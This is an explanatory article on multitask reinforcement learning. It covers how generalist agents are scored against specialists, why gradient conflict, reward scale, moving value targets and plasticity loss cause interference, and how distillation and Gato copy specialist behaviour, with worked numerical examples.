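# Multitask reinforcement learning at scale: can one agent hold a large repertoire of skills?

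## What does it mean for one agent to have many skills, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights of its neural network so that later actions earn more reward. Researchers have mostly trained a separate network, called a specialist, for each problem, such as a particular Atari game or robot motion. Multitask reinforcement learning trains a single network, called a generalist, on many problems. One generalist could replace many specialists, and researchers also hope that skills overlap, so that practice at grasping a cup shortens the practice needed to grasp a screwdriver.

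A generalist agent has to keep all its skills in the same weights. A learning algorithm can work on many tasks without producing such an agent. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, give the example of DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings but learns a separate model and policy for each.

### One task

Consider a simulated robot arm at a desk that has to open a drawer. The task comes from RoboDesk, a small set of manipulation tasks included in the 200-task benchmark of *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025). The *state* is the condition of the simulated world at one instant, here 73 numbers that give the positions and speeds of the arm and the objects. The agent receives an *observation*, which may hold less information than the state. For instance, a single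 camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. The agent then chooses an *action*, five numbers that move the arm, and the simulator computes the next state and returns a *reward*. One episode is 100 steps of this loop.

A sparse reward pays only when the drawer is open. A dense reward also pays for progress, such as bringing the gripper nearer the handle. Either way the agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

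r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For tasks without a standard discount factor γ, Hansen and colleagues set it by episode length, using 0.95 for a 100-step episode and 0.995 for a 1,000-step one. A reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one at 0.95 and about 90% at 0.995.

The *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. Most agents in this field also learn a *value function* Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. This estimate matters because the reward for opening a drawer arrives long after the reach that made it possible. Agents usually learn the value function by moving Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next step. The training target therefore contains the network's current errors, and a disturbance to some estimates can spread to others.

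### Many tasks, one average

A task is an environment together with a reward or a success test, so opening the drawer and pressing a button on the same desk are two tasks. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the multitask objective compactly. Draw a task τ from a distribution p(τ), let a single policy π(a | s, τ) act in it, and maximise the expected discounted return over both the draw and the acting:

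maximise over π: E over τ ~ p(τ) of E over π of [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, expresses the same idea by sampling the environment (such as a particular kitchen or office) and the goal separately.

Because the objective is an average, a policy can raise it by gaining a lot on one task and losing a little on three others, without being competent at every task. The designers also choose the task distribution p(τ) and the scale of the rewards. If one game gives rewards in the thousands and another in single points, the first dominates the average unless the designers rescale the rewards.

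The τ in π(a | s, τ) is *task conditioning*, and RoboDesk shows why an agent may need it. Its tasks share one observation space, so an agent that receives only the 73 numbers gets the same input whether its job is to open the drawer, slide the door or press the green button. If six such tasks are equally likely and an episode leaves time for one attempt, no policy can succeed more than one time in six without further information. Obando-Ceron and colleagues formally describe this as a partially observable problem, in which the agent has to infer the task from the effects of its actions.

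The simplest way to tell an agent which task to perform is a task index, a row of 200 digits in which a single 1 marks the current task. Because this index has no room for a 201st task, Hansen and colleagues instead give their agent, Newt, a sentence such as "Open the sliding door", which a frozen language model turns into a vector. The instructions raised Newt's average score from 0.371 to 0.438 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the largest gains where tasks look alike. An index did equally well on the training tasks, so any advantage of language over an index would have to come from new tasks.

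A demonstration can also specify the task. Gato, the agent presented in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), by default starts a control task with the first part of a successful episode of that task as its prompt. Sometimes no label is necessary. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports one policy that plays 57 Atari games without being told which game is running, presumably because it can identify the game from the screen.

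### Three routes to a generalist

In *online reinforcement learning*, the agent collects its own data, so it can find behaviour better than anything a teacher would have shown it. The main weakness is exploration. An agent that never happens to open the drawer never receives the reward for opening it, and an agent with hundreds of tasks can fail this way on any of them.

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed archive of recorded steps and their rewards. The agent learns which actions led to high rewards and can in principle do better than the average behaviour in the archive, but it cannot test its guesses by acting. TD-MPC2, the algorithm Newt builds on, learned up to 80 tasks this way from 545 million steps recorded from specialist agents.

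*Behaviour cloning* ignores the rewards and trains the network to predict the recorded action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Gato learned its 604 control tasks this way. For each simulated task, the DeepMind team recorded a specialist agent and found it effective to keep only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. Hansen and colleagues object that the quality of the demonstrations ultimately limits such a policy. Gato is evidence about how many skills one network can store and reproduce, but it gives little evidence on whether trial and error across all 604 tasks at once would have found those skills, because they had mostly been found beforehand, one task at a time. Reed and colleagues note that they could in principle have used online or offline reinforcement learning instead.

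Recent systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Newt first trains on 4,020 demonstrations from specialists and then practises online on all 200 tasks. Player-1, a game-playing agent by Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), starts from 6,044 recordings of gameplay and continues with reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic environments. The final score alone does not show how much of such an agent's skill came from copying and how much from practice.

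### What 100% stands for

Raw returns do not average sensibly. *RN-D* (2026), a paper on a single-task algorithm, lists reference scores for standard simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, random actions earn about 19 points and an established algorithm called TD3 earns 3,226. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the figures are −289 and 10,574. A return of 3,000 is therefore close to the reference on Hopper and far below it on HalfCheetah. The standard remedy is a linear rescaling between two reference points:

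normalised score = (agent − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

This turns the score of 3,000 into 93% on Hopper and 30% on HalfCheetah. The subtraction matters as much as the division because random actions can score well above zero. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) gives reference scores for a simulated humanoid's crawling task, where random actions earn 273 points against a target of 700. Without the subtraction, an agent that had learned nothing would get 39% on this task.

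Everything then depends on what sits at the top of the scale.

Gato is scored on a scale from random to expert, where 100% is the score of the specialist whose recordings it copied. *Vintix II* (2026) uses a similar scale and states that the aim is to measure how well the agent matches its demonstrator, not its absolute skill. An agent that copies a poor demonstrator can therefore score 100% and still be poor. Some papers, including *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also cap the scale at the expert's score, so an agent that beats its expert gets the same score as one that equals it.

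On Atari's random-to-human scale, 0% is random play and 100% is usually an average human player, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes its reference scores from professional game testers. Human scores have no fixed relation to the best achievable scores. In some games agents score many times the human level, and the PopArt paper uses a logarithmic axis because normalised scores differed by several orders of magnitude between games. In others the human score is so high that all the agents score close to 0%. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports this problem and adds a second scale, on which 100% is the score of a standard algorithm after 50 million steps.

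A pretrained language model already solves many tasks before reinforcement learning begins, so its starting performance is a more useful zero point than random behaviour. *ChemOPD* (2026), a study of chemistry tasks, sets 0 at the shared starting model's performance and 1 at the level a specialist reached. If the starting model is 60% correct, the specialist 70%, and the generalist 66%, the generalist has recovered 60% of the specialist's gain, though it trails the specialist by only four points. A generalist that fell to 55% correct would score −50% on this scale. The ratio becomes unstable when the specialist barely improved, and *ChemOPD* leaves out measures where the specialist's advantage over the starting model was 0.02 or less.

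Most of Newt's scores run from zero to a fixed bound, as either success rates or returns divided by a task's nominal maximum. Hansen and colleagues warn that a score of 1.0 may be out of reach on some tasks, and even specialists trained until they stopped improving averaged 0.80. A score of 1 need not be the maximum. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) sets 1 at each humanoid task's official success threshold, which a good agent can exceed.

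### Same mean, different agents

Averaging normalised scores can mislead. In an invented example with ten tasks on a random-to-expert scale, agent A scores 45% on every task, while agent B scores 90% on five tasks and 0% on the other five. Both have a mean of 45%.

The usual alternatives to the mean do not help here. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticise the mean because a few outlying tasks can dominate it, and the median because zeros on nearly half the tasks leave it unchanged. They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. For A and B the median and the interquartile mean are also 45%. A count of tasks above a bar separates the two agents at once:

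| Bar (share of expert score) | Tasks where A clears it | Tasks where B clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 0 | 5 |

Plotting this count for every possible bar gives a *threshold curve*, also called a performance profile. The curve does not settle which agent is better. B has five skills and five gaps, and is useful to someone who knows which five tasks it can do. A may have ten weak skills or none, depending on whether 45% of the expert's return means a slow walk or a fall halfway across the room. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) stipulates a ranking that places an agent of broader ability above one that is expert on fewer than half the games and scores nothing on the rest.

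Gato's best-known result, above 50% of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, is one point on such a curve. Papers differ in what they count to draw these curves. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) averages repeated training runs before counting tasks, whereas *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) counts every run separately, so readers can see when a method works only on lucky runs.

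Player-1 shows how an average success rate can obscure large differences between tasks. Its smaller version succeeded in 38% of attempts on 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each. If the chance of success had been 38% on every task, the agent would have completed about 294 of them at least once. It completed 209 and never completed the other 91. It also succeeded in at least four of the eight attempts on 136 tasks, compared with about 110 if the chances had been equal.

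The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Player-1 succeeded in 52% of attempts at combat tasks and 10% of attempts at harvesting tasks, and the benchmark has two combat tasks for each harvesting task. Weighting the two groups equally would have lowered the overall rate from 38% to 31%. For this reason, *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot benchmark, averages over five kinds of ability instead of over its 42 tasks.

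### Equal data, in two senses

To test whether learning many tasks makes an agent worse at each one, researchers can compare it with specialists, but they must specify how much data each gets. Newt trained for 100 million environment steps over 200 tasks, or 500,000 steps per task. A single specialist given the same total data would get 100 million steps on its one task, 200 times as many as Newt had on that task. Given the same data per task, it would get 500,000. A team of 200 specialists with 500,000 steps each matches Newt both in total and per task. Hansen and colleagues also trained specialists for 5 million steps each, a billion altogether, which is ten times Newt's data by either measure.

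Scores depend substantially on the training budget. In *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, the mean success rate of 148 specialists rose from 13.5% to 19.6% when each one's training increased from 500,000 to 2 million steps. A generalist trained for 2 million steps in total across the same 148 tasks would have had about 13,500 steps per task. The choice of budget can also favour one method over another. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran their main comparison with Newt at 10 million steps instead of 100 million to reward fast learners. That is 50,000 steps for each of the 200 tasks.

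Step counts are an incomplete measure of training. Newt's 100 million steps exclude its demonstrations, which came from specialists that had used roughly a billion steps of their own. The specialists took an estimated 1,300 hours on one graphics processor, while Newt took 4.6 days on two, or about 220 processor-hours. Newt used less computing time overall but more per step, so training both for the same number of steps would not have equalized computation.

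### Three claims to keep apart

"One agent can do many things" may mean that a single set of weights holds many skills. A threshold curve tests this by showing how many training tasks the agent performs at or above each score, provided the threshold used to judge success corresponds to useful behaviour. Gato passes this test when the threshold is half the expert's score.

Having many skills may mean that the agent *performs each skill at specialist level*. Testing this requires comparing the agent with specialists on each task, on a matched budget, with specialist performance as the top of the scale. Gato's curve does not show that it meets this standard, and Reed and colleagues report that the specialists that generated its Atari training data still outperformed it on Atari.

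Having many skills may also mean that the repertoire extends to new tasks. High scores on the training tasks can't show this, so it must be tested on held-out tasks. Luo and colleagues, for example, treat strong play within a game and transfer to another as separate achievements. Tasks can also be new to different degrees. An agent can handle a new level of a familiar game but fail completely at a game with unfamiliar rules.

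## Why can learning one task make an agent worse at another?

A generalist agent uses the same weights for all its tasks, so a training step that improves it at one task also changes what it does in the others. Researchers call this interference when it makes the agent worse at those other tasks. Interference has several causes, and a remedy for one often has no effect on another.

### Gradients that point in opposite directions

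Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient. An agent learning several tasks has one gradient per task. The basic method averages these gradients and takes a single step.

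Suppose a network has just two weights and two tasks, with these gradients:

g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

Lowering the first weight would help task 1 and hurt task 2. The dot product of the gradients is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

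The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.15, −0.05). For a small step, each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

- task 1: 4 × (−0.15) + 0 × (−0.05) = −0.60
- task 2: (−1) × (−0.15) + 1 × (−0.05) = +0.10

The step has made the agent better at task 1 and worse at task 2.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. When the dot product is negative, it replaces g₁ with

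g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Here |g₂|² is 2, so g₁′ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The same operation on g₂ gives (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). The new average is (1, 1.5), so the weights move by (−0.10, −0.15). Task 1's loss now falls by 0.40 and task 2's by 0.05. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the operation for every conflicting pair, in random order.

However, PCGrad lowered the two losses by only 0.45 in total, while the plain step lowered them by 0.50. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict alone is harmless, since averaging the gradients still gives a downhill direction on the combined loss. They attribute the harm to a "tragic triad" of conflicting gradients, gradients of very different sizes, and high curvature, which means that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move.

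Curvature changes the result of the example. Suppose lowering the first weight by d changes task 1's loss by −4d + 20d², which is lowest at d = 0.10. The plain step lowers the weight by 0.15 and overshoots this minimum, so task 1's loss falls by only 0.15 instead of the predicted 0.60, while task 2's loss still rises by 0.10. The PCGrad step lands at the minimum. The total loss across both tasks falls by 0.05 with the plain step and by 0.25 with PCGrad.

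Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. They used both the ten-task version (MT10) and the full set (MT50). Combined with a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), PCGrad solved all the tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50. Plain multitask SAC learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Specialists eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more steps of experience on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

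In theory, training with PCGrad can stall if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, although noise in the data makes this unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method called CAGrad, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and points out that it depends on the random ordering to work well. This dependence suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

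### Rewards of different sizes

Gradients can be unequal because games score on different scales. If a typical return is 5,000 points in one game and 5 in another, and the agent's value estimates are 10% too low in both, the errors are 500 and 0.5. Standard updates are proportional to the error, so other things being equal, the first game's gradient is 1,000 times as large. The average of the two gradients is almost entirely the first game's, so the agent improves at the second game only when updates for the first happen to help.

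An early remedy was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping changes the task, because an agent that gets the same credit for small and large prizes learns to collect prizes often, whatever their size. It also leaves part of the imbalance in place, because a game with frequent rewards still has larger returns than one with rare rewards, and returns grow as the agent improves.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* therefore normalises each task's returns separately. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each game's returns and trains the network to predict (G − μ)/σ, where G is the return. If the first game has a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, a return of 5,000 becomes 1. If the second has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a return of 5 also becomes 1.

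Every update to the running statistics μ and σ changes the value that a given network output represents. PopArt compensates by adjusting the last layer at the same time. For example, when μ = 4 and σ = 1, an output of 1 represents a value of 5. If the statistics change to μ = 6 and σ = 2, PopArt adjusts the layer so that the output becomes −0.5, which still represents 5.

With unclipped rewards on 57 Atari games, this correction raised one agent's median score from 0.3% to 107% of the human level. With clipped rewards, the median rose from 60% to 111%, so imbalance had been limiting the agent's scores even with clipping. Player-1 uses a related correction that normalises, within each environment, how much better an action turned out than expected.

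A later remedy replaces the usual squared-error value loss, whose gradients grow with the error. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* divides the range of possible returns into bins, has the network assign a probability to each bin, and trains it with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers use. The gradient on each bin's score is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1. Because the bins need a fixed range, the method also divides each task's rewards by the best return achieved in that task so far. In tests on nine humanoid tasks, normalising returns only partly reduced the gradient imbalance, and adding cross-entropy balanced the gradients much better.

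### Targets that move

In supervised learning, the labels are fixed. If training on one kind of image makes a network worse at recognizing cats, the cat photographs are still labeled "cat" and the next batch corrects the mistake. A value function has no fixed labels, because its target is the reward plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next step.

Suppose that opening a drawer earns a single reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the agent currently estimates the value of the next state at 0.80. The target for the current state is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If a training step on a different task, pressing a button, pushes the estimate for the next state up to 1.20, the target becomes 1.14, which is more than the agent could ever earn, although nothing about the drawer has changed. Training then pulls the current state's value towards 1.14 and the value of the state before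 it towards 1.08. Real rewards eventually correct the error, but the correction has to spread backwards from the end of the task while training on other tasks keeps disturbing the same weights.

This instability can matter more than other forms of damage even when an agent learns only one task. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained single-task agents on three control problems with added noise. Unstable value learning was the main cause of failure in the hardest settings, ahead of any gradual decline in the network's ability to learn.

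### Networks that stop learning

That decline is called *loss of plasticity*. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. Researchers look for symptoms such as inactive neurons, weights that keep growing, and internal features that become nearly identical. They disagree about the cause. *AltNet* calls it unknown, whereas *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes from the constant change in an agent's training data, one of which is that the gradients progressively weaken.

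Training too much on early experience can do lasting damage to an agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which an agent trained excessively on its first 100 steps of experience and then performed worse for hundreds of thousands of steps. This is worrying for a generalist agent because it learns the easy tasks first, and training too much on them may make it worse at the harder ones.

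Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *One Model for All Tasks* when they trained a single agent, UniZero, on eight Atari games. It quickly mastered Pong, a simple game of reflexes. In Seaquest, which requires much more exploration, it improved at first and then collapsed. At the same time, the share of silent neurons rose sharply and the network's internal activity grew out of control. Pu and colleagues think the gradients from the easy games overwhelmed those from the hard ones. The timing is consistent with silent neurons causing the collapse, but they may only have accompanied it.

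Giving the network the identity of the current game did not prevent the collapse. A hard limit on the size of the network's internal activity prevented it but lowered final scores. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network.

Training on more tasks does not always reduce plasticity. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found many silent neurons when they trained large networks on the ten tasks of MT10, but almost none when they trained equally large networks on all 50 tasks. They suggest that a varied set of tasks keeps the whole network in use. Their tasks share one robot, one workspace and frequent rewards, so they are much more alike than Atari games, which may explain why adding tasks helped. The larger networks still achieved higher success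 rates on MT10 despite their silent neurons, so a count of silent neurons is a weak guide to how well an agent is learning.

### Tasks that never pay

Sparse rewards cause a different kind of failure. Until the agent first opens the drawer, all the useful gradients come from tasks where it already receives reward, so training fits the shared weights only to those tasks.

This could be common. As a rough estimate, suppose random behaviour opens the drawer once in 10,000 episodes, and the agent has 500,000 steps for the task, or 5,000 episodes of 100 steps. Its chance of ever seeing the reward is about 39%. With 200 such tasks, it would never see a reward on around 120. Balancing gradients cannot help with those tasks, because their gradients are zero and stay zero at any weight.

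Dividing training equally among tasks gives solved tasks as much training as unsolved ones. Pu and colleagues removed each task from training once the agent had solved it and added small sets of new weights for the remaining tasks. On 18 control tasks, their agent reached the specialists' level with 28.5% fewer steps.

### Thousands of robots at once

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these remedies in one system, testing four basic algorithms and seven multitask methods. Its benchmark, MTBench, runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics processor. It contains the 50 Meta-World tasks, rebuilt for a different robot arm, and 20 parkour tasks in which a four-legged robot climbs boxes, crosses stepping stones and weaves between poles.

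The choice of basic algorithm mattered more than the choice of multitask method. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn only from data that the current policy has just collected, while *off-policy* algorithms such as SAC store old experience and reuse it many times. Reuse helps when data is scarce, but here the simulator produced data faster than SAC could learn from it. On MT10, 200 million steps took PPO about 22 minutes and SAC about 12 hours, and PPO still reached a much higher success rate. When SAC made as few updates as PPO, it ran as fast but almost never succeeded. PPO's advantage probably depends on fast simulation. On real robots, where every attempt takes time and wears out hardware, reusing old data would matter much more.

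PPO trains two networks, an *actor* that represents the policy and a *critic* that represents the value function. Joshi and colleagues measured the angles between the tasks' gradients in both networks and found the conflict mostly in the critic. To check that this mattered, they removed the critic and scored actions by the rewards actually collected up to the end of the episode, a method called GRPO. This makes individual updates noisier, but thousands of parallel robots average out much of the noise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the success rate after a billion steps. FAMO adjusts each task's weight during training without changing the direction of its gradient.

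| Method | MT10 success (%) | MT50 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 87.0–88.0 | 60.9–65.4 |
| PPO without a critic (GRPO) | 88.3–94.0 | 73.3–75.6 |
| PPO with a separate output layer per task | 81.4–88.2 | 71.5–76.6 |
| PPO with PCGrad | 83.2–88.3 | 55.5–64.1 |
| PPO with CAGrad | 79.2–86.3 | 64.8–70.5 |
| PPO with FAMO | 82.5–91.6 | 73.3–75.8 |

Removing the critic raised the average success rate on MT50 from 63.3% to 74.5%, as much as the best balancing method did. McLean and colleagues found a consistent result with SAC, where shrinking the actor barely lowered performance but shrinking the critic lowered it substantially. This makes sense because the critic has to predict returns on each task's own scale, while many of the tasks require similar arm movements from the actor.

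Language models offer a partial parallel. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds much less interference between tasks when a language model learns by GRPO than when it learns to imitate written answers. GRPO compares several of the model's own answers to the same question, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out of the update. The paper attributes part of the difference to this cancellation. However, in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks still had much larger gradients than others, without any larger gain in performance. Differences in reward did not explain the imbalance, so normalising rewards would probably not remove it.

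On parkour, the bottleneck was exploration. The robots earned reward only for moving towards the next waypoint, and on difficult ground they became overcautious. Robots trained with plain PPO reached 54.5% of the waypoints on the hard courses, and the three gradient-balancing methods raised this to at most 56.0%. Joshi and colleagues then introduced a *curriculum*, in which each robot started on the easiest of ten terrains and moved to a harder one after completing at least 80% of the course. The curriculum raised plain PPO's result to 68.1%, and adding the best balancing method improved this by less than half a percentage point.

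### Is gradient balancing worth the trouble?

Joshi and colleagues conclude that resolving gradient conflict consistently matches or improves on plain PPO, but their results are more mixed. On MT10, CAGrad's whole interval lies below plain PPO's, and on MT50, PCGrad's average is lower than plain PPO's. FAMO produces a large gain on MT50, but it works by reweighting tasks, and giving each task its own output layer did about as well.

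*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) had already challenged the earlier successes. Kurin and colleagues simply summed the task losses and tuned the agent as carefully as a single-task one, with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights in the actor, and better reward normalisation. No specialised method significantly beat this baseline on MT10 or MT50. One MT50 run took about 15 hours with plain summing and more than a week with PCGrad, which computes a separate gradient for every task. They believe the baseline did badly in the original PCGrad experiments because it lacked reward normalisation.

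They also prove that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks at every step. In the two-weight example, the altered gradients summed to (2, 3), which equals 1.25 × g₁ + 3 × g₂. PCGrad had in effect weighted task 2, which had the smaller gradient, 2.4 times as heavily as task 1. Much of its benefit could therefore come from evening out gradient sizes, which reward normalisation does with less computation.

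Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested the same idea on supervised tasks. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, using a range of fixed weights to trace the best available trade-off between the two languages. Every specialised method landed on that curve, so fixed weights could match its results. Computing the separate gradients cut training speed by more than half, while spending the same computation on a network four times as deep improved translation into both languages. A coarse search for the learning rate, the size of each training step, caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, enough to make a new method appear better than existing ones.

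On the other side, Yu and colleagues found that changing only the sizes of the gradients worked much worse than full PCGrad, which suggests that direction matters too. *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced conflict by limiting which weights each task uses, and beat the previous best method on MT50 by 7.6% when learning from recorded data. But that comparison is with other specialised methods, and a well-tuned plain average is the harder test. Translation is also a poor model for an agent whose data and targets shift as it learns, and Kurin and colleagues did not tune any method specifically for MT50.

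Even so, the results favour normalising rewards and tuning the plain average before trying anything more elaborate. Balancing the sizes of the tasks' gradients has repeatedly helped, while the case for altering their directions rests largely on comparisons with weak baselines. When Pu and colleagues added a gradient-correction method to their Atari agent, each training step took about 40% longer and only some games improved. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) adds that such methods can reduce performance where the conflict is weak.

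### When sharing helps

The same shared weights can also greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance*, point to pairs of Meta-World tasks that need nearly the same behaviour. To press a button or close a drawer, the arm moves to a certain place and pushes. Opening a door and opening a drawer both begin with grasping a handle and differ only afterwards, when the door swings and the drawer slides.

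He and colleagues use this overlap to collect better data. While the agent practises one task, a second policy chooses every few steps which task's skill should control the arm. An agent that can open doors but not drawers can use its door skill to reach the drawer handle, where pulling earns a reward. The method considers another task's skill only if the value function predicts that it will earn at least as high a return as the current task's own skill, and it does not borrow skills for tasks the agent has already mastered. Adding the method to several existing multitask methods improved final performance and learning speed.

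This kind of overlap seems more likely when the tasks share a robot body. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* reports that if all the tasks use the same robot, a large enough network performs better when it trains on more tasks, and can outperform specialists.

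## Can one network copy hundreds or thousands of specialists?

Much of the interference described above comes from learning from reward, where value estimates differ in scale, training targets move and some tasks never yield a reward. A generalist can avoid these problems by cloning the recorded behaviour of specialists, each trained on one task. The specialists do all the exploring, and the generalist's training targets stay fixed.

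Two groups introduced this route in 2015, both using Atari games. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained a "student" network to copy specialist "teachers". The teachers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate a value for each joystick action and take the action with the highest value. A student trained to reproduce these values reached only 34% of its teacher's score on Breakout. Two actions often have nearly equal values, say 2.00 and 2.02, and a squared-error loss puts little weight on the small difference that decides which one the teacher takes.

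Rusu and colleagues therefore divided the values by 0.01 and turned them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. The gap of 0.02 becomes a gap of 2, and the better action gets a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. A student trained on these probabilities reached 95% of the teacher's score on Breakout. Probabilities also lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so a game can't dominate training just by having large rewards.

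On three games, a single student averaged 117% of its teachers' scores, while a DQN of the same size that learned all three games by trial and error reached 84%. On ten games, a student four times the size of one teacher averaged 89%, with results ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. A DQN trained jointly on the ten games did no better than chance on most of them, but it was a weak baseline because it lacked the per-game normalisation that PopArt later supplied.

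Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, copied eight Atari teachers into a network no larger than one of them. The student's performance levelled off after about 5 million frames per game, compared with up to 50 million for the teachers. They describe the student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, but this is generous because its average scores were only 59% of the teacher's on Crazy Climber and 68% on Space Invaders. On Seaquest, it reached 28%. They suggest that a poor teacher may be hard to copy, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Rusu and colleagues' student comfortably beat its own Seaquest teacher.

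Unlike an agent that learns by trial and error, a student that trains only on its teacher's recordings rarely sees what follows a mistake, because the teacher rarely makes one. Suppose the student makes a wrong move on one step in 1,000. If it can recover at once, it loses about one step in a 1,000-step episode. If each mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which it plays badly until the end, it loses about 370. In a 100-step episode, the same mistakes would lose it only about 5 steps, so the damage grows much faster than the length of the episode.

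Parisotto and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the student play during training while the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation. In theory, the student's shortfall then grows at most in proportion to the episode's length, whereas it can grow with the square of the length if only the teacher plays.

### Gato: every task as a stream of tokens

Atari games share one screen format and one joystick, but a network that copies specialists controlling different bodies needs a common format for their inputs and outputs. Reed and colleagues created one for Gato in 2022 by turning everything into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. They split text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 and cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses were already integers. They compressed continuous numbers, such as joint angles, into the range from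 −1 to 1 and assigned each to one of 1,024 bins.

Each time step then became a row of observation tokens, a separator, and a row of action tokens. Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in such sequences. The training loss counted only text and actions, so Gato was not trained to predict its next observation. To act, it produced the action tokens one at a time, and the software converted them back into a button press or a set of joint torques.

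Gato exceeded half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, but that count falls quickly at stricter thresholds. Of 45 Meta-World tasks, it exceeded 50% of the expert's score on 44, 80% on 35 and 90% on 3. On the 30 standard tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, it exceeded 50% on 21 and 80% on 18. It did best on BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, exceeding 80% of the expert's score on 43 of 46 levels.

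Gato reached at least the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games beat the average human on 44, and the teachers had also scored below the human average on the other seven. Gato's teachers were therefore good enough for a much better Atari result. All of the Atari-only network's weights and training were used for Atari, whereas Atari made up about a fifth of Gato's training data. On Meta-World, a network of 79 million parameters trained only on recordings from 50 specialists succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. The best joint training in MTBench reached about 75% on its version of the same tasks, although with a different robot arm.

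Reed and colleagues also compared three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and found that average performance rose with size. They did not train a larger network because it would have been too slow to control a real robot.

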